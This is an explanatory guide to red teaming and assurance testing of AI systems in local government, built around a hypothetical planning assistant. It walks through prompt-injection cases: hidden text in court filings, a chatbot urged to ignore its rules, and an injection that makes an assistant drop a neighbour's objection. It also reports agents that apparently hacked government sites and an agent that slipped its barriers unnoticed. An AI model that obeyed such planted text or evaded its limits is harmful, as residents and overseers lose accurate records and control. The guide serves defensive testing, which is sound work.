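# Red teaming and assurance testing of AI systems in local government

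## What are red teaming and assurance testing, and what AI do local governments use?

Assurance testing gives decision-makers evidence on whether an AI system is accurate, fair, secure and fit for its use. Red teaming is one kind of assurance testing, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. Local governments need both because they now use AI to answer residents, summarise case records, transcribe emergency calls and sort applications. A wrong answer can cause someone to lose a benefit, and poor security can expose a family's social care file.

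### Testing, evaluation and assurance

The UK's shared vocabulary comes from the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of test specialists from several departments. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, uses "testing" for checks on the whole system: the infrastructure, the links to other software, the screens people use and the data that flows between them. "Evaluation" is narrower and means measuring the AI model inside the system against agreed qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Boban also uses "evaluation" for interpreting test evidence in context. "Assurance" is the confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable, which decision-makers can gain from testing and evaluation.

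Testers cannot simply reuse their methods for ordinary software on AI systems, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office. AI systems work with probabilities, can change over time, and sometimes perform well in a laboratory but badly in real conditions. A program that calculates council tax gives the same bill for the same figures every time, but a language model may answer a question well one day and badly the next, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again.

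Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), think people overstate this difference. In the 1980s, faults in the ordinary software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in the order of operations that appears unpredictably and is hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa therefore treat AI red teaming as part of AI testing and evaluation, which they treat as part of the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades. They accept that the tools differ, but recommend adding AI tests to the existing process for approving software instead of building a second process, which suits a council with little money.

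The best-known definition of red teaming comes from US President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023), which called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and openings for misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition that closely follows the order's wording.

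Sources describe red teaming in similar words but disagree about who does it. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party. The 2023 order referred to collaboration with developers, and Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, count a company's own staff as a possible red team. When a supplier tells a council that a product "has been red-teamed", the council still has to ask who did the testing.

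What the red team attacked also matters. Majumdar and colleagues trace the practice from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, through Cold War simulations, to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems. Those exercises challenged a whole plan and its assumptions, whereas much AI red teaming, they argue, now looks only for flaws in the model. That criticism matters more to a council than to an AI company, because a council usually buys a finished model and can change only the documents, permissions, instructions and staff procedures around it. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) give another reason to look beyond the model: AI systems often contain flaws that no patch can remove, so defenders have to limit the damage by other means.

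### How an assistant with a knowledge base works

In 2025 Leeds City Council piloted a chatbot on its Money Information Centre website, which lists free help with debt, benefits, housing and energy bills. According to the council's public record of the tool, *Money Information Centre Chatbot* (2025), the software company Kainos built it around an existing language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The website serves as its knowledge base, the collection of documents it searches to answer questions.

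The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Before anyone asks a question, software copies the text of the website, cuts it into short passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a resident types a question, the software turns that into an embedding too and looks for the stored passages closest to it. The Leeds chatbot measures closeness by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as their meanings diverge. The software then gives the question and the closest passages to the language model, which writes a reply. The system collects any changes to the website every 24 hours.

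*AI Insights: RAG Systems* (2025), a UK government guide, explains that none of this alters the model. Staff can often correct an answer by correcting a page. But the search may fetch an irrelevant passage, and if the passages are incomplete or contradict each other, the model may still invent details to produce a coherent reply. A wrong answer about housing benefit can therefore come from an outdated page, a poor search or details invented by the model, and each needs a different fix.

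Larger assistants have more parts. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the national government's assistant, which has a router that sorts questions by intent, a filter that blocks unsuitable questions and a second filter that checks replies. Its developers used red teaming, automated scoring, expert review of conversations and live monitoring, but they warn that no such system is completely foolproof.

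Some council chatbots select prewritten replies instead of generating text. Barnet Council's *Ami Chatbot* (2025) describes a pilot of this kind, in which people wrote and approved the replies beforehand. This design prevents invented text, but other risks remain. Those Barnet lists include the chatbot sending a resident to the wrong page and a resident using it to report child abuse or domestic violence. The council also reports that the chatbot correctly answers 90% of the queries it has content for, a figure that excludes all other queries.

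### Four tests of one chatbot

The Leeds chatbot is simple enough to show how different kinds of test divide the work. The table sets out what each could find.

| Test | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test: an authorised attempt to break into networks and software | A way into the stored conversations, the hosting account or the feedback form | Misleading answers, which a perfectly secure server can still deliver |
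| Red-team exercise | Ways to push the chatbot off its subject, get past its filters or draw out financial advice it should not give | How often ordinary residents with ordinary questions get a wrong answer |
| Accuracy test | The share of common questions it answers well, and the subjects where it does badly | Hostile users, and questions that nobody put in the test |
| Governance audit | Whether the chatbot has an owner, impact assessments, a limit on keeping data and a route for complaints | Whether the answers are right and the safeguards hold |

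Leeds published some evidence on most of these. Experts helped to score the chatbot's answers, and on average 83% earned at least 3 out of 5 for quality. The council did not state how many questions the testers used, what a score of 3 means, or whether the answers scoring below 3 were concentrated on serious matters such as eviction. An average like this is useful for deciding whether to continue a pilot, but it is a poor guide to the worst thing the chatbot might tell someone in trouble. This is presumably why Leeds separately tested whether the chatbot refers people in distress to emergency helplines.

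Leeds reports that a thorough security review dealt with potential vulnerabilities that could let a malicious actor corrupt the chatbot. It does not say whether the reviewers tried to break into the hosting, manipulate the model, or both. The evidence on governance is clearer. The council completed a data protection impact assessment in February 2025 and an algorithmic impact assessment in March, and it keeps conversations for 30 days. The assessments show that the council considered the risks, but only the other tests can show whether the precautions work.

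### From assistants to agents

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or changing records. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also uses the ability to act to distinguish agents from generative AI, which produces content in response to a prompt. *An agentic AI primer* (2026), from Jisc, the UK's digital agency for colleges and universities, defines agents more strictly. Under its definition, an agent receives a goal instead of fixed steps, plans how to reach it, uses tools or other systems, observes the results and adjusts, and continues over many steps.

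Some products are hard to classify as either chatbots or agents. Denver's chatbot, Sunny, answers simple questions and also takes non-emergency reports about things like potholes, as Denver7 describes in *After Council pushback, Denver's AI chatbot faces uncertain future* (2026). Taking a report is an action, though a fixed form could do the same job and Jisc would probably not call that an agent. (Denver's council voted nine to three against a five-year, $3.9 million extension of the supplier's contract.) The system's permissions matter more to a tester than its label. A resident who gets a bad answer from the Leeds chatbot can check it against the linked page, but an agent with access to a case system may wrongly change a record before anyone reads anything. Testers of agents therefore have to check whether a person can stop the system or take over, as well as what it writes.

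### What one city found when it looked

The share of councils using no AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year, according to a Local Government Association survey that The MJ reports in *AI use increases but barriers remain*. Such surveys show how many councils use AI but give less information about which tools their staff use.

Internal auditors in Fort Worth, Texas, surveyed 27 city departments in 2025 for the city's *Artificial Intelligence Audit*, published in February 2026. Eighteen departments used AI, five said they did not, and four did not reply. Six of the 18 used it only for routine office work such as drafting memos and emails.

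The other twelve departments used AI more heavily. Emergency staff used it to transcribe and summarise 911 calls, to translate for callers who do not speak English, and to separate emergencies from other calls. Transportation staff used it to decide which roads and storm drains to maintain first. City attorneys used it to look for similar cases and draft confidentiality agreements. ChatGPT was used in 17 of the 18 departments, but the auditors' list for the twelve heavier users has 26 entries, including a song generator and a companion chatbot. Mistakes in some of these uses could do more harm than a clumsy memo that wastes a supervisor's time, since a wrong address in the transcript of a 911 call could send an ambulance to the wrong street.

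The auditors conducted a governance audit. They read policies, sent out the survey, interviewed staff, watched employees produce documents with AI and assessed the city's internal controls. They did not attack any AI system or measure how often one was wrong. They found that the city had a written policy, and that an outdated version from 2023 was still available to employees in February 2026. They also concluded that employees check what AI produces, but they based this partly on watching employees do it, and people tend to be careful when an auditor is present.

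The auditors identified no use of AI with protected confidential, personal or health information in the departments they sampled. But they noted that the police and emergency communications departments must handle such information, and that both use an AI platform built for 911 centres. The audit did not establish how accurate or secure that platform is, though it is probably the most consequential AI in the city.

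### Why the inventory comes first

Fort Worth's auditors found AI use hard to track, in part because AI-assisted work can look like an employee's own. This hinders every kind of testing, because local governments can't test systems they haven't identified. Without an inventory, they red-team the systems the public can see, such as a website chatbot, and miss others, such as a summarising feature inside social care software.

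A departmental survey is a good start, but many departments do not know what AI they have. In the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), 61% of the respondents who used or sought outside AI suppliers named understanding how AI is embedded in a product as a moderate or great barrier, and 58% named understanding how to evaluate it. Agents make this harder because suppliers now build them into everyday office software, as *AI Insights: Integrated Agents* (2026) describes. A manager may report in good faith that a package has no AI when its last update added some.

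A useful inventory entry records who owns the system, who supplies it, which model it runs on, what data it reads, what it can change and whom its errors would hurt. A council can use these facts to assign a risk tier, which sets how much testing the system needs, and to tell testers where to begin. The Leeds and Barnet records contain most of this information, but they are exceptions because the UK requires such records only from central government departments and recommends them elsewhere, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. In the United States, Lebanon, New Hampshire, posts a public list of every AI tool it uses, according to WSFL's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns*.

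The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* (2025) requires state agencies to inventory all their AI systems, but it requires local governments to review only those that make, or could alter, a decision with a significant effect on someone's access to a government service. The law also exempts tools for preparatory tasks, which might well include call-transcription tools. A city that lists only the systems it must review could therefore leave out one it badly needs to test.

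### What sets local government apart

A council has a harder job testing a chatbot than a shop does, because residents cannot switch to another council if the chatbot misleads them about council tax. Councils also have legal duties to residents. British authorities must comply with the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law, so unequal error rates between groups of residents are a legal problem as well as a technical one. In Fort Worth, employees must assume that anything they type into an AI tool may have to be disclosed under the state's public information act.

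Councils already use AI in services that hold unusually sensitive records. In a County Councils Network survey, 70% of the English county and unitary councils that reported using AI used it in adult social care and 54% in children's services, according to UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI*. The same councils said shortages of staff, money and training were holding them back. The small technical teams that install such systems are often the only people available to test them.

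Most of the software belongs to outside suppliers. Barnet's chatbot came from Ami Ltd, a small company under contract to Capita, the outsourcing firm that provides the council's customer services. The UK guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (2024) requires a public service to get a supplier's explicit consent before including its software in a test. A council in Barnet's position may therefore need permission from two companies to test its own chatbot, and that permission is easiest to get before the council signs the contract.

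## Where are the weak points in a local government's AI system?

Los Angeles, Austin and Honolulu use AI to speed up planning and permits, according to *AI in Local Government*, a short guide from CivAI and the National League of Cities to the risks cities face. Planning is a useful example because many of its documents come from people who want a particular decision.

Suppose a council buys an assistant that reads planning applications and drafts replies. A homeowner who wants a rear extension sends a message and uploads drawings and a supporting statement. The assistant searches a knowledge base of planning policies and past decisions, and its language model drafts a letter to the homeowner and a summary for the planning officer. The assistant can also open files in the case system, change an application's status and send email. The supplier occasionally replaces the model. The table traces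 the application through this system.

| Point | What can go wrong by accident | What an attacker could cause | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's message | The assistant takes a question about a fence for one about a wall | It leaves its role or reveals its instructions | The resident who relies on the answer |
| Uploaded files | Software misreads a measurement on a scanned drawing | Hidden text tilts the summary towards the applicant | Neighbours, whose objections count for less |
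| Knowledge base | An old size limit sits beside the new one | False guidance enters the collection | Every applicant until someone notices |
| Model | It invents a policy | It follows the attacker's text over the council's | The applicant, and the officer who trusted the draft |
| Output | The letter quotes another household's file | A link in the draft leads to a fake login page | People named in the files, and staff who lose their passwords |
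| Connected tools | The assistant closes the wrong case | It alters records or emails files to an outsider | Applicants who miss deadlines, and anyone in the records |
| Supplier's update | The new model reads drawings less well | The new model gives way to attacks the old one resisted | Users of every council that bought the product |

### Instructions from the wrong person

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the assistant, for example in the message box of the planning website. If the assistant can reach only public information, the attacker gets little beyond odd replies on their own screen. The risk is greater if the assistant can also open other households' files.

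Prompt injection is indirect when the injected text sits in a document or message that the model reads. The homeowner's supporting statement, a neighbour's objection or a consultant's report could contain it. An officer who asks for a routine summary may see nothing wrong, because the text need not be readable by a person as long as the software can process it (Smith, 2026, *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*).

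People with a stake in an official decision have already hidden instructions for AI in the documents they submit. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* (2026) describes a man representing himself in a Connecticut court who, in July 2026, hid text in a motion telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The judge noticed it on a printout and made him file on paper from then on. The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect. In Brazil, two lawyers hid an instruction in a filing to a labour court that does use AI. The court's system flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about $16,000.

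Like these litigants, a planning applicant submits a document to persuade an official. Both cases are public because somebody caught the text, so they don't show how often such text goes unnoticed. Mondaq also points out that most AI policies tell staff to check the tool's output, which does little about a document written to manipulate the tool. An officer can check every sentence of a summary against the file and still miss that the summary leaves out the strongest objection.

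### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, addresses the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone enters database commands into an ordinary web form. Engineers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

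A language model does not receive instructions separately from other text. Software joins the council's instructions, the officer's request, the retrieved policies and the homeowner's statement into one stream of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the stream and predicts again. A label such as "the following comes from the applicant" is also made of tokens, so it can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the text after it, but it cannot prevent that text from affecting the prediction.

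Developers can train models to favour the operator's instructions, mark outside text more clearly or run software that looks for attacks. David C expects these measures to reduce the risk, but thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its powers for them. He advises that if a council cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

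*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition held with the UK and US governments' AI institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through emails, files, web pages and similar material. An attack normally counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least.

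Those attackers had advantages a homeowner would lack. They could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-step attacks like these. However, a real attacker may have more time. VentureBeat reported figures that the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and rose to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

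If the attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, a 17.8% chance of success on each would make success almost certain long before the 200th. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that some attacks or tasks fail however often someone repeats them. The gap between 0% and 78.6% is more useful to a council, because both results came from the same model. A council can therefore learn little about its planning assistant from a supplier's figure for the model alone.

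### Bad documents and poisoned ones

The knowledge base can mislead applicants even when no one attacks the system. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* gives the example of a resident who asks the chatbot whether she needs a permit for a small second home in her backyard, gets the wrong answer and builds the home. When the city enforces its rules, she may have to alter the building, even though she has a screenshot of the city's own advice.

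It is unclear who would pay if a resident lost money by relying on a local government's chatbot. In a Canadian case about a bereavement fare, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That ruling does not bind American courts, and the UNC School of Government notes that North Carolina's courts have not decided whether a local government would be liable. Immunity could protect the government and leave the resident to bear the loss.

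Poisoned data is false or harmful material that someone deliberately places where an AI system will learn from it or look it up. In the planning example, the easiest place to plant it might be a folder that holds public comments, consultants' reports and old decisions without distinguishing them from official policy. A search for hidden commands could miss poisoned data because it does not have to contain any instructions. If a document looks like guidance but gives the wrong height limit, the assistant could repeat the error while working as designed.

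Poisoning also lasts longer than an injection in a single application, because a false policy in the knowledge base can affect every applicant whose question retrieves it, while hidden text in the homeowner's statement affects only that case. Checking where each document came from addresses this better than checking the model.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

The assistant can leak records by accident. If it searches every planning file the council holds, a question about one address may bring up a neighbour's confidential complaint about building work there, and the model may put the complainant's name in the draft. Keeping the file off the public website would not prevent this, because the assistant can search the council's internal files.

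An attacker can cause the same kind of leak on purpose. Smith cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data, even if the recipient never opened it. Researchers exposed the flaw and Microsoft has since fixed it, but many assistants, including the planning assistant, meet the conditions that made it possible: they read messages from strangers, can see private files and can send information out.

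The way software displays a model's output can be a weakness too. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, an assistant on the legal research platform vLex. When a user asked for quotations from the document, a fake login screen appeared over the chat, and anything typed into it went to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it. Mondaq argues from this case that organisations should rank AI tools by what they can execute rather than by what they can read. That seems right for the risk of harmful actions, but a read-only tool may still show confidential records to the wrong person.

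The risk is even greater when the assistant has tools that can change things. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. With the planning assistant, an attacker could then change the status of applications and send email from the council's address. A council comes close to giving an applicant those powers when it lets the assistant read the applicant's files and use those tools in the same session.

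The officer who checks an assistant's draft may not notice that the assistant has been manipulated. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asked an assistant for urgent emails, and text in a marketing message made it mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user received a list that looked ordinary. A planning assistant could similarly mark an objection as dealt with and then produce a letter that looks normal. Dziemian and colleagues say that most agents keep a record of their actions, but that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

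CivAI and the National League of Cities cite a 2025 IBM report in which 97% of AI-related security incidents involved systems without proper limits on the data and other systems they could reach. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI systems lacked such limits that year. If nearly all did, so would nearly all systems involved in incidents, whether or not the limits would have helped. The better argument for limits is that they still apply after the model has followed the wrong instruction.

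### What a supplier can change

A supplier's product may not suit the city that buys it. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 pilots that Royall's team ran for San Antonio, Texas. Classification systems trained on closed campuses in distant cities often failed in San Antonio, and the interfaces connecting suppliers' products to other software were poorly documented and insecure. Such a product can fail even if nobody attacks it, and an intruder can bypass the model by getting in through the interface.

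An update can change the risk without changing anything the officer sees. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of how AI models perform on safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for prompt injection in late 2026. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A supplier could replace the first with the second to save money and leave the assistant's name and screens unchanged.

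In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, a survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the consultancy Deloitte, one state's chief information security officer called it a "major concern" that suppliers automatically turn on AI features in products already in use. The study also found that 78% of the officers surveyed expected security breaches through contractors and other third parties to threaten their state in the coming year, up from 44% in 2022. This was the highest share for any threat in the study's comparison.

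### Marty and the forbidden phrase

Van Buren County, Michigan, learned about some of these weak points when one or two users spent part of a week trying to push its chatbot, Marty, outside its role. The county described these attempts around the start of October 2025. Marty answers residents' questions using information on the county's website, and the county warned visitors that it was still a work in progress.

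The first set of questions was about avoiding property tax. The user asked about removing a roof and what else to hide before the assessor arrived. According to Van Buren County's *Marty AI*, the chatbot refused to help with fraud and pointed the user to hardship programmes, payment plans and appeals. In the second set, the user tried direct prompt injection, urging Marty to ignore its rules, reveal its training data and write computer code. Marty produced a little code.

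Staff read the logs and changed the chatbot within hours. They stopped it from giving programming advice and from pretending to be a different bot when users asked it to. They also banned the phrase "prompt injection".

Banning the phrase "prompt injection" is a poor remedy because an attacker doesn't need to use it. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. The county's filter is even weaker because it blocks the name of the attack rather than a phrase attackers commonly use. It could also turn away a resident who reasonably asks whether the county has tested Marty for prompt injection. The ban may deter a few bored imitators and takes almost no effort, but the danger is that someone will count it as protection.

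Stopping Marty from giving programming advice makes more sense, because a county chatbot has no reason to write code. But if staff did this by adding an instruction to the model, a later user could try to get around that instruction too. The county wrote that Marty had become faster at refusing illegal requests, but it published no repeat test to support this.

The logs were the most useful part of the response because they let staff see exactly what had happened instead of relying on screenshots. In *Marty AI Helps Residents, Frees Staff Time for What Matters Most*, the county said Marty was on course for at least 10,000 questions a year. That is about 27 a day, few enough for one person to skim. A large city would need software to pick out the suspicious questions.

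Marty's failure did little harm because the chatbot worked from public web pages and gave the user only some code. The planning assistant could fail in the same way, but it has access to private files and an email account, so even a fix within hours might come too late.

### Attacks carried out with AI

The attacks described so far all target an AI system. Attackers can also use AI as a tool against a victim that may have no AI of its own. The two kinds of attack need different defences, because screening uploaded files will not stop an intruder with a stolen password, and updating the council's servers will not remove hidden text from a planning statement.

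In September 2025, a group that Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments. CivAI and the National League of Cities report that the group had roughly 30 targets and automated 80% to 90% of the work. The two organizations expect small and midsized city offices to be most at risk, because cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth attacking.

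In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. It gave the model to more than three dozen technology companies so they could repair their software first. Jenkins (2026) reported in Pluribus News that the project had found more than 10,000 serious security gaps by June. Councils benefit from the repairs only once they install them. Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, worried about expert predictions that hackers would have similar models within six to nine months, or between December 2026 and March 2027.

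WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* (2026) reports on an intrusion into several Mexican government bodies and a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The security firm Dragos found that the attackers had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore networks, write tools and attack passwords. Claude identified a system connected to the water controls as a likely target without anyone pointing it out. The attackers failed to get into those controls, and the AI made them faster but gave them no new methods. Faster attacks are still a problem for councils that rely on having weeks to install updates.

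Attackers can also combine the two kinds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to search for weaknesses in other models, including openings for prompt injection, because its existing red teaming could not keep pace. OpenAI built it to fix its own products, but an attacker with a similar system could automatically generate and try many versions of a hidden instruction.

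Some intrusions in 2026 came from AI agents rather than attackers in the usual sense. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) describes agents that apparently turned to hacking while looking for public data. According to a security executive in The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026), a research agent in an Australian case got round the barriers meant to stop it, and nobody noticed for months. Councils publish large amounts of planning and property data, so their websites are natural places for such agents to look.

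### How ready governments are

The best-known measure of readiness in the United States is the NASCIO and Deloitte survey of the chief information security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Only 22% of them, or about 11 of 52, were extremely or very confident that their state's information was safe from cyberthreats, down from 48% in 2022.

They trusted local government even less. 26% were at least somewhat confident that state information was safe from threats arising within local government and public universities, down from 59% in 2022. Unlike the 22%, this figure includes people who were only "somewhat confident", so the gap between state and local government is wider than it appears from the two numbers.

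Confidence is an imperfect measure of security, because an officer who has just learned about a new threat may feel less safe even with better defences. AI also doesn't seem to explain the whole fall in confidence. The share of officers who saw AI-enabled attacks as a threat for the coming year fell from 71% in 2024 to 55%. Budgets and outside help have shrunk too. Sixteen per cent of the officers reported budget cuts, compared with none in 2024. The share of states that turn to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments with cyberattacks, fell from 57% to 24% after it lost federal funding and began charging for membership.

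Suisun City, California, which has 29,000 people and years of budget deficits, shows how an attack can disrupt a government with few reserves. Malicious software entered its network on 7 August 2026. The city closed City Hall for a week and moved its 911 dispatchers to the county's centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A crippling cyberattack hit a small California city, shuttering City Hall* (2026). The city manager thought it might take until Halloween to restore every system. Officials did not know who was responsible, and nothing reported so far links the attack to AI.

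## How is a red-team exercise carried out?

Much of the work in a red-team exercise comes before and after the attacks. Ahmad and colleagues describe four stages in OpenAI's exercises with outside testers: choosing testers suited to the open questions, deciding which version of the system they may use, giving them instructions and a way to record results, and turning the results into tests. A council also needs permission at the start and someone to fix problems at the end. The table applies ten steps to the planning assistant described above.

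| Step | What it starts from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and scope | The inventory entry, the supplier's contract and a system owner | Signed permission, a list of what testers may touch, and a contact who can stop the test |
| Test environment | The list of systems in scope | A copy of the assistant with invented applicants and an email account that cannot reach the outside world |
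| List of harms | The assistant's permissions, past complaints and planners' knowledge | Specific harmful results, each with a way to tell whether it happened |
| Access | The harms and the people who might cause them | An account and background documents for each tester |
| Attempts | The accounts, the list of harms and a time limit | Attacks that worked and attacks that failed |
| Logging | Every attempt, including the failures | A record that another person can count and repeat |
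| Severity rating | The confirmed successes | Findings in order of urgency |
| Report | The rated findings | A summary for managers and restricted detail for whoever makes the repairs |
| Repair | The findings, each with an owner | A changed system |
| Retest | The changed system and the original attacks | Findings closed or left open, and new tests to keep |

### Permission and a safe place to test

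Attacking a computer system without permission may be a crime, so testers need written authorisation that covers the supplier's software as well as the council's. Majumdar and colleagues recommend rules of engagement for testers and legal protection for those who follow them in good faith. For the planning assistant, the rules might allow testers to upload files and send messages to the test copy but forbid them to touch the live case system. If a real resident's record appears, testers should stop and call the named contact.

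The scope of an exercise determines what it can find. In December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. Like Majumdar and colleagues, CSET found that most exercises examine only the model, partly because testers have little time. An exercise that tested only the planning assistant's model would miss problems in the search software, the case system and the email account.

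A safe test environment lets testers attack a system without harming anyone. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one. CAISI's staff used AgentDojo, which gives an agent imitation tools in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent received an ordinary task and came across data containing an attack. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. The staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding new scenarios, and a council planning a week of testing should allow time for such work.

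Invented records can also make leaks easier to spot. If the test copy holds a confidential complaint from a person with a very unusual made-up name, software can search every letter and email for that name.

A copy never matches the live system exactly. Ahmad and colleagues note that only a system already in public use has all its real protections, including the staff and software that respond to misuse, but by then the public has been exposed to its faults. A council could test the copy before launch and then, under the same authorisation, run a few harmless checks on the live assistant to confirm that it behaves like the copy.

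### What to look for, and how much to tell the testers

Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" One answer for the planning assistant is that an applicant could make a neighbour's objection disappear from the officer's summary. Testers then need a result they can observe, such as an email sent to an address that does not appear on the case, because two people may disagree about whether the assistant "behaved unsafely".

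CSET proposes defining narrowly what the model may do and using the exercise to test whether it stays within those limits, because a list of forbidden results always leaves something out. This would be difficult for a general chatbot, which has thousands of legitimate uses, but a planning assistant has perhaps a dozen. Any other action, such as opening a file unrelated to the application, counts as a failure even if nobody anticipated it.

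Testers should have the same access as the attacker they imitate. A tester with an ordinary applicant's account shows what a member of the public could do. One with an officer's account can test how staff could misuse the system, a risk that Majumdar and colleagues say most AI experts overlook. A third might see the assistant's instructions and logs and therefore find more weaknesses per day, but that tester's success rate is a poor guide to an outsider's chances.

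### People and programs as attackers

In manual testing, people write the attacks and read the replies. In automated testing, software generates the attacks, often with another language model, and may also grade the results. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed approach in which people write the first attacks and software produces many variations of them.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated testing using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a public training platform. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. However, successful manual testers finished about five times faster on some challenges that called for creative reasoning.

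These figures probably overstate what automation adds. The users chose their own methods, and those able to write attack software may have been better attackers anyway. The researchers also first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so people who soon gave up counted mostly against manual testing. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the platform.

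The gap was much wider in OpenAI's results for GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Appen, a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, points out that this comparison covers one set of predefined indirect prompt injection scenarios and does not show whether people or programs are better at red teaming in general. Even so, so large a difference is good evidence that software is now better at this particular task.

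GPT-Red may not do every job better. OpenAI acknowledges that it has had less training on attacks spread over several messages and on material other than text, which matters for planning files because they are full of scanned drawings and long correspondence. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) also supports using both human testers and software. It reports that human testers often miss strange but effective inputs that software finds, while people have invented some strategies that automated systems did not find on their own and that then worked on many models.

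A council could use people to work out how someone might abuse a planning application, and software to try each idea hundreds of times.

Both kinds of tester should log every attempt, with the time, the system's version and settings, the text and files they supplied, the passages the assistant retrieved, the tools it used and its reply. A log of replies alone can miss an attack that changes a record but leaves the reply looking normal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that scoring errors often cannot be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because other researchers' logs were not detailed enough.

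### The record of one finding

A finding is a record of one weakness, with its evidence, severity, cause and owner. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record the exchange with the model, the category of problem, the risk level and their reasons for choosing it. A council also needs to record what it did about the problem. The example below is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and date | PA-07, 14 April |
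| System | Planning assistant, test copy, supplier's March release |
| Kind of attack | Indirect prompt injection in an applicant's supporting statement |
| Tester's access | Ordinary applicant account, with no knowledge of the assistant's instructions |
| What happened | The officer asked for a summary. The assistant left out a neighbour's objection and marked it as dealt with. |
| Who could suffer | The neighbour, and the officer who decides without seeing the objection |
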